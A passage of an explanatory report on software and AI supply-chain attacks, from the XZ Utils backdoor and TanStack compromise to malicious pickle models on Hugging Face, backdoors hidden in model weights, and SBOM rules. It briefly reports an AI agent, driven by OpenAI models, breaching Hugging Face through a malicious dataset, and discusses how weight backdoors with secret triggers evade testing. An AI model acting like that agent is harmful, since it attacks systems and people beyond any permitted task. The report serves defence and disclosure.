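*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker gained control. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. The next year, another account complained about slow releases and put pressure on Collin, who replied that Jia Tan would have a bigger role in future. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could approve changes alone.

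XZ Utils got some outside inspection from Google's OSS-Fuzz, which tests important open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs. In 2023, Jia Tan became OSS-Fuzz's contact for XZ and asked it to switch off a feature that was incompatible with the tests. The backdoor later relied on that feature. A bot labelled the request ready to approve because it came from a maintainer of the project, and OSS-Fuzz soon accepted it.

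Jia Tan planted the backdoor in February 2024, in two parts. The first was a pair of compressed files in the project's public repository, labelled as test data. They looked normal because compression tools are tested on sample files, including damaged ones. Anyone could download the files, but nobody could tell by looking that they contained a hidden program.

The second part was a line in a build script that unpacked the hidden program. Jia Tan put this line only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that Linux distributions download and compile. GitHub, the website that hosted the project, also generated archives directly from the repository, and those did not contain the line.

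When a distribution compiled the tampered archive, the script inserted the backdoor into a library called liblzma. Several distributions had modified OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins, in a way that made it load this library. An attacker with the right secret key could then run any command on an affected machine without logging in.

### How an engineer noticed

Andres Freund, who develops the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new version of XZ, up from 0.3 seconds. The backdoor caused the delay by searching through the names of functions in the computer's memory. Freund had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory.

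Freund first suspected Debian's copy of XZ, then traced the problem to the original release archives. In the disclosure, he wrote that he was "*not* a security researcher". He disclosed the problem about five weeks after the release, when few distributions had adopted the new version, most of them only in test editions. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) describes the discovery as "aided by a stroke of luck".

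The public files were very useful once Freund had a reason to look at them. Freund could follow the script from the archive to the supposed test data, see that no test in that release used those files, and show that the crucial line was missing from the repository. Another engineer soon isolated the injected code. Lins and colleagues consider it a major strength of open source that many experts can join an investigation. But a slow login started this one, and nobody is known to have spotted the backdoor by reading the public files.

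### What could have exposed XZ earlier

A component list would not have exposed the backdoor, because it would have correctly listed XZ Utils 5.6.0, a genuine release. The archive's digital signature was also genuine. In *xz backdoor*, Collin confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the tampered archives. A list would have helped only after Freund's disclosure, when administrators needed to find the affected machines.

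Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line. But C developers often add generated build files to their archives, so differences were normal. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates automatically, and for nine the researchers could not work out where the code came from.

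A build record could have helped more. If an independent service had created the archive from the repository and recorded how, Jia Tan could not have added a line to it by hand. Distributions would have benefited only if they rejected archives without such a record, and in 2024 that would have excluded a lot of legitimate software. Jia Tan could also have put the line in the repository, although more people might have seen it there.

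Some projects use reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Lins and colleagues point out that this doesn't help if everyone starts from the same tampered archive. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes compiling XZ a second time from an independently obtained archive and comparing the results. The comparison might still have missed the backdoor on NixOS, a Linux distribution. According to Freund, the script acted only during builds of Debian or RPM packages, which NixOS doesn't use.

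*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes a defence that works even if no one detects the attack. It separates the phases of a build so that the compiler can read source code but not test files, which would have kept the hidden program out of the finished library.

### event-stream: a new maintainer and a new dependency

In 2018, Dominic Tarr gave control of event-stream, a popular npm package, to a stranger who had volunteered. Tarr had lost interest in the package and wrote in *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) that "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package". Sharing publishing rights with contributors had been common since npm's early days.

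The new maintainer made event-stream depend on another package, flatmap-stream, which contained code for stealing Bitcoin from certain digital wallets. Anyone could see the change of maintainer and the new dependency, but the public record didn't show who the new maintainer was or why they wanted the job.

The malicious version was available for almost two months. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* reports that the attack was discovered because the attacker had used an outdated function, which caused a warning message in a different program. It puts the number of affected downloads at over 12 million, while Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) gives 8 million. Despite these millions of downloads, nobody found the malicious code by inspecting the package. Many of the downloads were probably automatic, and people who chose the package had little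 reason to read code that appeared to work.

A component list would have included flatmap-stream, and comparing it with the previous version's list would have shown that the package was new. Someone would still have had to find the addition suspicious. A build record would have been little help, because event-stream's authorized maintainer had published the new version.

### Log4Shell: not knowing where the library was

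Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep a log of events. If a logged message contained text in a certain format, Log4j could fetch code from an address in that text and run it. An attacker might only have to type the text into a search box. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw, later named Log4Shell, in November 2021, after the feature had been in the public source code for eight years.

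Log4j's developers could repair the library, but its users also had to find their copies. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event*, software developers had built it into millions of systems. Many organisations had never chosen Log4j, but had received it inside products they bought or as a dependency of a dependency.

The Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, found that the organisations that responded most effectively knew where they used Log4j. Few organisations could respond as well or as quickly, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure*. The most effective ones also had technical resources and established procedures, so the finding doesn't show how much a component list alone would have achieved. But an organisation that could search a complete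 list for "log4j" would have avoided days of guesswork, and the incident has become a standard argument for SBOM rules.

A list would not have led anyone to the flaw in the previous eight years. A build record would not have either, because the published library matched its source code, which contained the flaw.

### Ultralytics and Shai-Hulud: files that didn't match their source

Ultralytics is a Python package for running image-recognition models. In December 2024, an attacker tampered with the automated system that built its releases and added a program that used victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious releases were available for over 12 hours. The project's public source code did not contain the added program.

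Users found the Ultralytics compromise. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) describes reports that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub and that a processor was running at 100%. Someone had therefore compared the published file with its source, which nobody is known to have done for XZ before Freund.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how build records helped investigators find the cause. The records showed that the first malicious releases had come through the project's normal build system, so the attacker must have altered either the source code or the build. Investigators later found tampered files in the build system's cache, a store of files that it reuses to save time. The attacker published a second round of releases directly, using an old password-like token that the project had not cancelled.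 Those releases had no build record and no matching activity in the repository. Installation software could have rejected them automatically, but it did not yet check for build records.

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud attacked npm. When a programmer installed an infected package, a script ran automatically, stole any passwords and tokens it could find, and used them to publish infected versions of the victim's packages. Developers outside npm noticed the malicious versions and reported them. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counts 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions.

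The contents of every infected package were public, but each was published under a trusted maintainer's name and could cause harm as soon as someone installed it. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) reports that later waves also spread through stolen credentials and installation scripts. A missing build record could have exposed some of these releases, but only where a package's genuine releases normally had one.

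### TanStack: a valid record for a malicious file

The attack on TanStack in May 2026 is the most instructive recent case because the malicious files had valid build records. TanStack publishes JavaScript packages for building websites. One of them, react-router, has more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* by the security company CybelAngel. CybelAngel calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid build records.

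According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), the attacker proposed a change to the project's code, and an automated job ran the proposed code to measure its effect on file size. While running, the code left tampered files in a cache that the project's release system also used. The attacker then withdrew the proposal, which left no visible change. About eight hours later, the release system loaded the tampered files. Code in those files took a temporary publishing credential from the system's memory and uploaded 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes.

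The build records correctly named TanStack's own release system as the origin. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), a response from SLSA, the project that sets the standard for these records, says that nobody could distinguish them from those of legitimate packages. It attributes the fault to the build system, because a record contains only what that system observes. SLSA's stricter level requires builds to be isolated from one another so that one build cannot tamper with a cache another uses.

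Another public record showed that the release system's tests had failed, so it never reached the step that normally publishes packages, yet new versions appeared on npm. This mismatch was a clue, but TanStack had no alert for it. An outside researcher published a detailed warning about 20 minutes after the upload. TanStack says it was lucky that the attack broke the tests, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

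Even after the warning, npm's rules prevented TanStack from deleting most of the malicious versions, because other packages depended on them. The attack also reached companies that build on TanStack's packages, including OpenAI. IAPP's *The OpenAI TanStack incident* reports that the attack affected two OpenAI employees' devices, and that attackers took a limited number of credentials but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no customer data. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that a business using a supplier's AI must also work out what such an incident means for its own system. If the benefits-advice firm relied on an affected supplier, it could not learn from a reassuring public statement which credentials it needed to replace.

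Attackers have kept using similar methods. In October 2026, they used stolen GitHub tokens to both submit and approve malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models (Arghire, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). Requiring a second person's approval protects little if the attacker can also give that approval. In November, attackers used the release system of another project, Ethersphere, to distribute malware that steals cryptocurrency (The Hacker News, *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware*, 2026).

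### Comparing component lists and build records

| Incident | Main failure | Use of a component list | Use of a build record |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | File did not match source, and nobody could read the test files | Finding affected machines afterwards | Could have exposed the handmade archive |
| event-stream | Nobody looked | Showing the new dependency | Little |
| Log4Shell | Nobody caught the flaw for years, then users did not know what they had | Finding affected systems quickly | None |
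| Ultralytics | File did not match source | Finding affected machines afterwards | Narrowed down the cause, and could have exposed the second round |
| Shai-Hulud | File did not match source | Finding affected machines afterwards | Could have exposed some releases |
| TanStack | File did not match source | Finding affected machines afterwards | None in spotting the malicious files |

Component lists would have helped mostly with the clean-up, provided they included exact versions. A company with only "TanStack" on its list could not have used it to determine whether it had installed one of the 84 malicious versions. Build records could have stopped some attacks before installation, but only if installation software had checked them and refused files that failed.

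A firm could also wait a week before installing any new version. This would have avoided the malicious TanStack and Ultralytics releases, though not XZ or event-stream, which went undetected for much longer. The firm would have to make an exception for urgent fixes, such as the one for Log4Shell. Waiting also works only if someone else installs or examines the new version during that week.

### Why these incidents are a biased sample

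Researchers can study only the attacks that somebody noticed. The XZ attack slowed down logins, the event-stream attack caused a warning, the Ultralytics attack overloaded a processor, and the TanStack attacker broke the tests. Attackers who avoid such mistakes are less likely to appear in the record, so these cases probably make detection look easier than it is. Lins and colleagues argue that the security community must assume other attacks as sophisticated as XZ are already in use.

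Some less prominent attacks have lasted longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. The report appeared in October 2026, more than three years after the campaign began.

The sample also leaves out most successful detections. GitHub, which owns npm, says it scans every version of the more than 30,000 packages published there each day. Hundreds of new packages a day contain malicious code, and few make the news. Automated inspection of published code is therefore routine, at least for known kinds of attack.

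False alarms make scanning less useful, as in the earlier example of scanning models for backdoors. GitHub says that wrongly flagging even 1% of packages would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. It therefore has a person review each detection before acting on it, and a worm can spread during that review.

These incidents also cannot show whether open-source software is safer than closed software, because all six involved open-source projects. Outsiders might never have heard of a similar attack on closed software, and would have found it harder to investigate. To measure how much inspection publishing code brings, researchers could choose packages at random and count how many someone outside the project had seriously reviewed.

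### Are weights more like source code or a compiled program?

Programmers can read source code, but the machine instructions compiled from it are very hard for people to follow. Model weights are closer to compiled code, because nobody can read through them to learn what a model will do. In this respect an open-weight model resembles XZ's test files, which were public but unreadable. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI advised projects not to accept opaque files from contributors, partly because of XZ. An integrator can't follow that advice with a model, since the weights are an opaque file.

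People can still analyse a compiled program with the right tools. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) compared compiled versions of XZ's library from before and after the attack. Language models first summarised what had changed in each function, then judged whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 reached the right answer from its own summaries and from those of the smaller GPT-5 mini, while GPT-5 mini did so only from GPT-5's summaries. This is a single famous case, and GPT-5 may have learned about the XZ backdoor from its training data.

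The method resembles subtracting a base model's weights from those of a fine-tune, which revealed planted behaviour in several of the experiments described earlier. Both require an older version without the backdoor. But a compiled program's functions have fairly distinct jobs, so an analyst can trace a suspicious one step by step, as Freund did, whereas a language model usually spreads a behaviour over many weights that also serve other purposes.

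Compiled programs have another advantage if their source code is public, because anyone can compile it again and compare the results. Nobody can do this for a model without its training data, and even with the data, the firm probably could not afford to retrain its model.

A half-second delay exposed the XZ backdoor, which was extra code that took time to run. A backdoor in a standard model's weights would not cause such a delay, because it only changes the values of numbers that the computer multiplies anyway. The computer does the same amount of work for each token with or without the backdoor.

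An integrator can, however, test a model, which is easier than testing many programs because the questions and answers are in plain English. Such tests would reveal common faults, much as anyone who tried the right kind of text would have found Log4j's dangerous feature. They would probably miss a backdoor with a secret trigger, just as login attempts without the attacker's key could not activate the XZ backdoor.

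Odd behaviour is also harder to interpret in a model. Freund knew roughly how long a login should take, so an extra half second needed an explanation. If the firm's assistant recommended the wrong debt charity once in 5,000 conversations, the staff would probably assume it was a common language model mistake.

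## Incidents involving published models and datasets

Researchers found abuse images in a training dataset, model files ran malicious code when people loaded them, strangers could take over trusted account names, and a software company did not disclose whose model its product was built on. The evidence for these problems came from the data, code stored with the weights, account records and network traffic. Nobody discovered them by analysing the numbers in a model's weights.

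### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Stable Diffusion, a family of models that make images from written descriptions, was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a dataset published by the non-profit LAION. The dataset contains links to images on the public web, not the images. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, each entry gives an image's address, a description, and a tag for whether the image may be unsafe. Anyone could download the full list of more than 5.85 billion entries.

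Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began searching this list for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) after a tip from AI researcher Alex Champandard, and described the search in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that Champandard had found an entry whose caption appeared to describe such material. An earlier complaint about another entry had received no response for seven months.

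Most US institutions are not allowed to view suspected child abuse images, even to confirm what they are, so Thiel needed a way to identify them without looking. He began with the entries that LAION's software had tagged as unsafe. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, reduced each image to a digital fingerprint and compared it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view the material, checked the matches. Thiel then used the confirmed images to look for similar ones in the dataset, because images of the same victims tended to cluster.

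The search found 3,226 suspected instances, about one in every 1.8 million entries, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. A random check of 10,000 entries would have had less than a 1% chance of finding one, so finding them required the whole list and a targeted method. The true number is probably much higher, because fingerprints identify only images that child-protection groups already know about, many of the links were dead, and LAION's tags were not always accurate.

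The weights of Stable Diffusion were also public, but they could not have shown whether the training data included images of child abuse. A tester might have established that a model could produce sexualised images of children. According to 404 Media, this ability had usually been explained as the result of combining what models learned from adult pornography with what they learned from ordinary pictures of children. A model trained on real abuse images could behave in the same way. The Stanford report also warns against assuming that the presence of such images had a large effect, saying that they probably had some influence on the models, but not necessarily a drastic one.

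Even the public list did not show exactly which images each model was trained on. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, and that another company, RunwayML, had released version 1.5. An investigator would also need a list of the images that passed the filter to work out how many of the 3,226 entries were used to train a particular model.

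LAION took down LAION-5B and a smaller dataset, LAION-400M, saying this was temporary while it made sure they were safe. It could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded. Publishing a cleaned version would also have been dangerous, because anyone with an old copy could compare the two and find the removed links. Thiel told 404 Media that sites should stop offering the datasets for download.

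Stability AI said it had fine-tuned its models to reduce any leftover effects and that it filtered both requests and images, though only on its own service.

Publishing a list of training data therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits, and a developer can check its data without publishing it. The developers of Imagen, Google's image generator, audited LAION-400M, found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and judged the dataset unfit for public use. Google told 404 Media that only the first research version of Imagen had used the dataset, and that the company never released that version.

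Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends checking images against lists of known abuse material when collecting a dataset. If a developer stated in the model card that it had done this, and with which tool, an integrator would learn something useful without receiving any harmful links. A vaguer statement, such as "we removed illegal images," could mislead readers even if it was written in good faith. LAION had told users that it filtered out illegal content, and it had tried to, but Thiel said it did not appear to have consulted child-safety experts at the start.

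### Why some model files can run code

In some formats, loading a model is like running a program. Python's pickle format stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. One of these instructions tells Python to call a named function with certain inputs. Normally, this function turns stored data back into tables of weights, but an attacker can instead name a function that runs a command on the computer. The command runs as soon as somebody loads the file, before the model is used.

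Models made with Keras, another popular toolkit, can have the same problem as pickle files. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) explains that they can include a "Lambda layer", a step that consists of the developer's own code.

The safetensors format avoids the danger because it cannot store such instructions. Its files hold numbers and a description of how to arrange them, and the loading software copies the numbers into memory without calling any function named in the file. Zhao and colleagues found in July 2024 that over 55% of the models they examined on Hugging Face still used pickle or a format based on it.

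### How many malicious models researchers have found

Security companies often publish alarming counts of unsafe models, but a scanner may flag a file only because it uses a function that an attacker could misuse. Two academic teams examined what the suspicious code did.

Zhao and colleagues worked with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that keeps its own copy of Hugging Face. Their software unpacked each file's instructions without running them, searched for risky functions, and then traced how the code used information, for example whether it read details of the computer and sent them over the internet. Researchers reviewed the results by hand. The review mattered because one risky function, getattr, appeared 3,775 times in model files, and they found no malicious uses of it.

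Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested models by running them with a tool called ModelShield. The tool loads a model on an isolated machine, gives it made-up input and records every request the model makes to the operating system, such as a request to open a file or connect to another computer. It reports a model only if the requests are harmful in combination. For example, it does not report a model just for reading a password file, but it does if the model then sends a similar amount of data to an outside address.

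| Scan of Hugging Face | Models scanned | Malicious models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, nearly all models up to July 2024 | 705,991 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Ali and Case, uploads from 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, continued scan to 19 August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

The scans covered different sets of models, so the table doesn't show that malicious uploads became three times as common. Zhao and colleagues scanned models that had been on Hugging Face for up to several years, which gave the site time to remove some of the malicious ones. Almost a fifth of the folders they scanned contained no model. Ali and Case scanned new uploads. They also checked 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other sites for sharing models, and found no malicious ones.

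The term "malicious" also covers a wide range of models. Some of the 91 models in the earlier study were demonstrations by security researchers. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 models and two of the later 105 as real-world malware, which is four in about 329,000 models, or about one in 82,000.

The count probably missed other malicious models. When Ali and Case ran four existing scanners on 10,000 models, the scanners flagged 565, and a manual check confirmed that eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. It can miss code that waits before acting, needs a particular input or works only on Windows. The number of scanner warnings is also a poor measure of how many models are malicious, since 557 of the 565 flagged models were false alarms.

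### What the malicious files did

The most common aim was to run other programs on the victim's computer or open a connection to the attacker. One of the real-world examples from 2026 was presented as a small Qwen model but opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on someone else's machine. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. Another, presented as a small fine-tune, collected the computer's user accounts, system details and settings, then sent them to outside servers. In the 2024 study, ten models from a single account opened reverse shells to servers in several countries, although they were labeled for research use.

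An integrator can often detect this kind of attack from the download alone. The fake Qwen model's weights file was only 10 kilobytes, when it should have been about 300 megabytes. Scanners also help, but of the 41 models that ModelShield found, the four other scanners each caught between 29% and 93%. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56%. The benefits-advice firm could avoid most of the risk by accepting only safetensors files and refusing to run any code that comes with them.

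HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's released model for filtering private information. The harmful code was in a separate Python file, loader.py, which downloaded a program that steals passwords from Windows computers. Storing the weights in the safetensors format would not have protected anyone who ran that file.

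The attacker behind a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, so the documentation made the fake more convincing. The download count was also misleading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but the attacker had almost certainly inflated the number. A useful record would have had to come from outside the repository, such as a page on OpenAI's website that linked to the genuine model.

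Datasets can also carry harmful code. Zhao and colleagues found nine malicious scripts among 176,386 datasets on Hugging Face, including one that stole passwords saved in the Chrome browser. In July 2026, an AI agent used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, drove the attack.

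### Trusted names that strangers could register

A model's name on Hugging Face combines the name of the account that published it with the name of the model itself. Programs often download a model by this name alone. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that the name might no longer belong to the original developer.

When an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, the account name became available again. A stranger could register it and create a model with the old name. Any program that still downloaded the old model by name would then receive the stranger's files.

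The risk was harder to notice if the developer had moved the model to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face then redirected requests from the old name to the new one, so programs kept working and their owners had no reason to update them. But if somebody registered the old account name and uploaded a model under the old model name, the redirect stopped and the programs fetched the new upload without showing an error message.

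The researchers tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services offered models from Hugging Face whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered some of these account names and uploaded models containing a reverse shell. When they deployed these through the two services, they gained access to the machines running the models. They then removed the harmful code.

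Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. It demonstrated the technique of claiming such names but does not report that criminals had used it. Zhao and colleagues had already listed the technique in 2024 as a way for attackers to exploit the reputation of former account holders.

An integrator that kept its original copy of the weights could detect such a swap by comparing the files, but a firm downloading the model for the first time would have nothing to compare. Testing the model's ancestry might not help either, because an attacker could fine-tune the genuine weights slightly and the result would still match the expected family.

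A record of the model file's hash would solve most of the problem. A hash is a string of characters calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. If the developer published the hash somewhere the attacker could not alter, any integrator could check the download in seconds. Unit 42 recommends a similar precaution called pinning, in which a program specifies a model's version as well as its name. An attacker's replacement would not match that version, so the download would fail. For important systems, Unit 42 suggests scanning a model and then keeping a private copy.

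After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models with missing owners, and it now stops customers from deploying them. But Unit 42 warned that anyone who fetches models by name alone was still at risk. A hash would confirm that the benefits-advice firm had the third party's file, but not that the model was safe, so the firm would still have to decide whether to trust the third party.

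### Kimi K2.5 inside Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026, Cursor, the maker of a popular AI programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model. The announcement didn't mention that the model was built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI.

According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn found out within hours by sending the tool's internet traffic through a program that displays it. The requests named a model whose name began with "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and one of its founders admitted that the company should have mentioned it from the start.

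The discovery depended on luck. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection on its previous model and soon blocked it again. The clue was only a label, which Cursor could have changed. Other companies may have used neutral labels for models they did not disclose, and such an inspection would not have revealed them.

Composer 2 is a closed model, so its users had no weights to examine. Even if Cursor had published them, comparing them with the Kimi base might have been difficult. A Cursor executive said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Ancestry tests have identified models after long additional training, but the clearest example in the earlier experiments had much less additional training relative to its base.

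Without the name of the base model, customers had no reason to look up independent tests of Kimi models, or to ask whether Cursor's training had removed any faults those tests had found. Government agencies and companies with rules about Chinese suppliers could not apply those rules. Customers also could not check whether Cursor was complying with Kimi's licence, a modified MIT licence. VentureBeat writes that Cursor may not have met the licence's attribution requirements at first. Moonshot responded supportively and said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial arrangement with a hosting company, Fireworks AI.

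Cursor could have named the base model in one sentence of its launch announcement, but EU law might not have required it to. Cursor's training used about three times as much computing as the base model's, which is nine times the level at which the European Commission normally treats a company that modifies a model as a provider in its own right. But the information that providers must give to integrators doesn't include which model theirs was built from.

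Cursor's later *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says that Cursor chose it after tests that included coding knowledge. But the report describes the data for the first stage of additional training only as a large mix of mostly code, so users can't tell whose code Cursor used or whether that code contained known security flaws.

The report also gives Composer 2's score on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. Cursor designed it partly because public benchmark questions often leak into training data. That is a good reason to use private tasks, but customers can't repeat the test without them. The next version, Composer 2.5, also uses Kimi K2.5 as its base, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5's additional training data as undisclosed.

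The benefits-advice firm could face the same problem if it bought a ready-made assistant instead of building one. The supplier might have built the assistant on an open-weight model that anyone can test, but the firm could not use those tests without knowing which model the supplier used.

### Backdoors in the weights themselves

None of these incidents involved a backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. Both Zhao and colleagues and Ali and Case scanned only for harmful code, so their counts do not measure how common such backdoors are.

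The July breach of Hugging Face raised the related worry that an intruder might have altered popular models on the site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. A hosting company can check for tampering by comparing its files' hashes with those it recorded earlier. This can show that a file is the one its developer uploaded, but not that it was clean when uploaded.

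The released Gaperon models contain a backdoor that switches their output language, but their developers disclosed it, so outsiders did not have to discover it in the weights.

If nobody had ever confirmed a malicious backdoor in a widely used model, how strongly that suggested backdoors were rare would depend on how likely testers were to find one. Suppose that ten popular models had backdoors. If testers had an independent 50% chance of exposing each one, all ten would stay hidden only about 0.1% of the time, so finding none would be strong evidence that fewer than ten models had backdoors. If the chance of exposing each one was only 5%, all ten would stay hidden about 60% of the time.

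Nobody knows the real figure, but it could be low, since the ToxScreen searches for unknown triggers all failed. Wide use helps expose common faults, but it may not expose faults triggered by a secret phrase, because even a million users may never type it.

A better reason to think such backdoors are rare, at least among ordinary criminals, is that people who want to steal passwords have easier options. A malicious pickle file can give an attacker control of a computer as soon as someone loads it. A backdoor in the weights helps an attacker only if a company deploys the model in a useful place and the attacker can get the trigger into a conversation. This argument is weaker for a government or a dishonest employee, who might be willing to wait years for access to one important system.

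A tester who found a suspicious phrase might be unable to prove that somebody had planted it, because an ordinary jailbreak can look similar. The most convincing proof would be poisoned examples in the training data, or a record showing who added them. Most developers of open-weight models publish neither their training data nor such records, which could help explain a lack of confirmed cases.

The benefits-advice firm can rely even less on the track record of popular models. Thousands of people may have tested the original developer's model, but perhaps only a handful have examined the third party's version closely, and the welfare conversations used to train it are still private.

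## Adoption of bills of materials for software and AI

Cursor's customers had no list of what Composer 2 was made from, just as many administrators had no list of which systems contained Log4j when the Log4Shell vulnerability was disclosed. Governments have responded to such gaps in ordinary software by promoting or requiring software bills of materials (SBOMs), and some now recommend similar lists for AI. If developers supplied accurate lists for their models, an integrator could read a model's ancestry and data sources in a standard file instead of trying to infer them from the weights. Adoption in software is several years ahead of adoption in AI, so it gives some idea of what to expect.

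### How a scanner uses an SBOM

GitHub can generate an SBOM for a project on its site. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, give an example with an entry for Rails, a toolkit for building websites. In simplified form, the entry looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | rails |
| Version | 1.0.0 |
| Licence | MIT |
| Package URL | pkg:gem/rails@1.0.0 |
| Relationship | The project depends on this package |

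A package URL combines a package's type, name and version in one standard string, such as `pkg:gem/rails@1.0.0`. (A "gem" is a package in the Ruby programming language.) A scanner looks up this string in a database of known vulnerabilities, which gives the range of versions that each flaw affects. If the database lists a flaw in Rails versions 0.9 to 1.1, the scanner raises an alert because version 1.0.0 falls within that range.

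The scanner compares only names and version numbers, not Rails' code, so it can check thousands of entries quickly. But if the SBOM omits the version or gives the wrong one, the scanner may miss a real flaw or warn about one that isn't there.

### From the 2021 US order to the Cyber Resilience Act

In May 2021, President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity that made SBOMs part of US policy on buying software. Two months later, NTIA published the minimum elements of an SBOM, which included seven data fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other unique identifiers, its relationship to other components, the author of the SBOM, and the date and time. The Rails entry covers four of these and also gives the licence, which was not one of the seven.

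The rules for carrying out the 2021 order were looser than the mandate people often describe. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that the main memorandum, M-22-18, did not strictly require agencies to obtain SBOMs. The memorandum did require them to get a "self-attestation", a software producer's own statement about its practices, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

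The White House budget office (OMB) withdrew M-22-18 in January 2026. Its new memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), calls the old processes "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. But each agency decides whether its contracts will require producers to supply an SBOM on request, so a company may have to supply one to some agencies and not others.

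In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (a different body from CAISI, which tests AI models) replaced the 2021 list with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). CISA worked with 17 other organisations, most of them from outside the United States. The new list has 17 data fields. The ten added since 2021 include the component's licence, a hash of its file, the tool that produced the SBOM and the author's digital signature.

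Under the new version, an SBOM should also list all components, including the dependencies of dependencies. The 2021 version covered only top-level dependencies, the packages that a program uses directly. When information is missing, SBOM authors should now say whether they don't know it or are withholding it. The document describes what organisations should ask for and produce, but it creates no legal duties.

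The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies fully from December 2027, covers "products with digital elements", which include software and connected devices. According to *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, manufacturers must produce an SBOM in a common machine-readable format for every such product they put on the EU market. They must also keep it up to date and use it in handling vulnerabilities.

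But the SBOM has to cover only top-level dependencies, and the manufacturer has to show it only to market surveillance authorities, if they ask. The manufacturer doesn't have to publish it, so a business customer that wants a copy will usually have to negotiate for one. The duties that ENISA lists also concern software components, not training data or test results. If the benefits-advice firm sold its assistant as an app, it would probably need an SBOM for the packages that load and run the model, but that SBOM could meet all of these duties without naming any source of training data.

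### Who produces, receives and uses SBOMs

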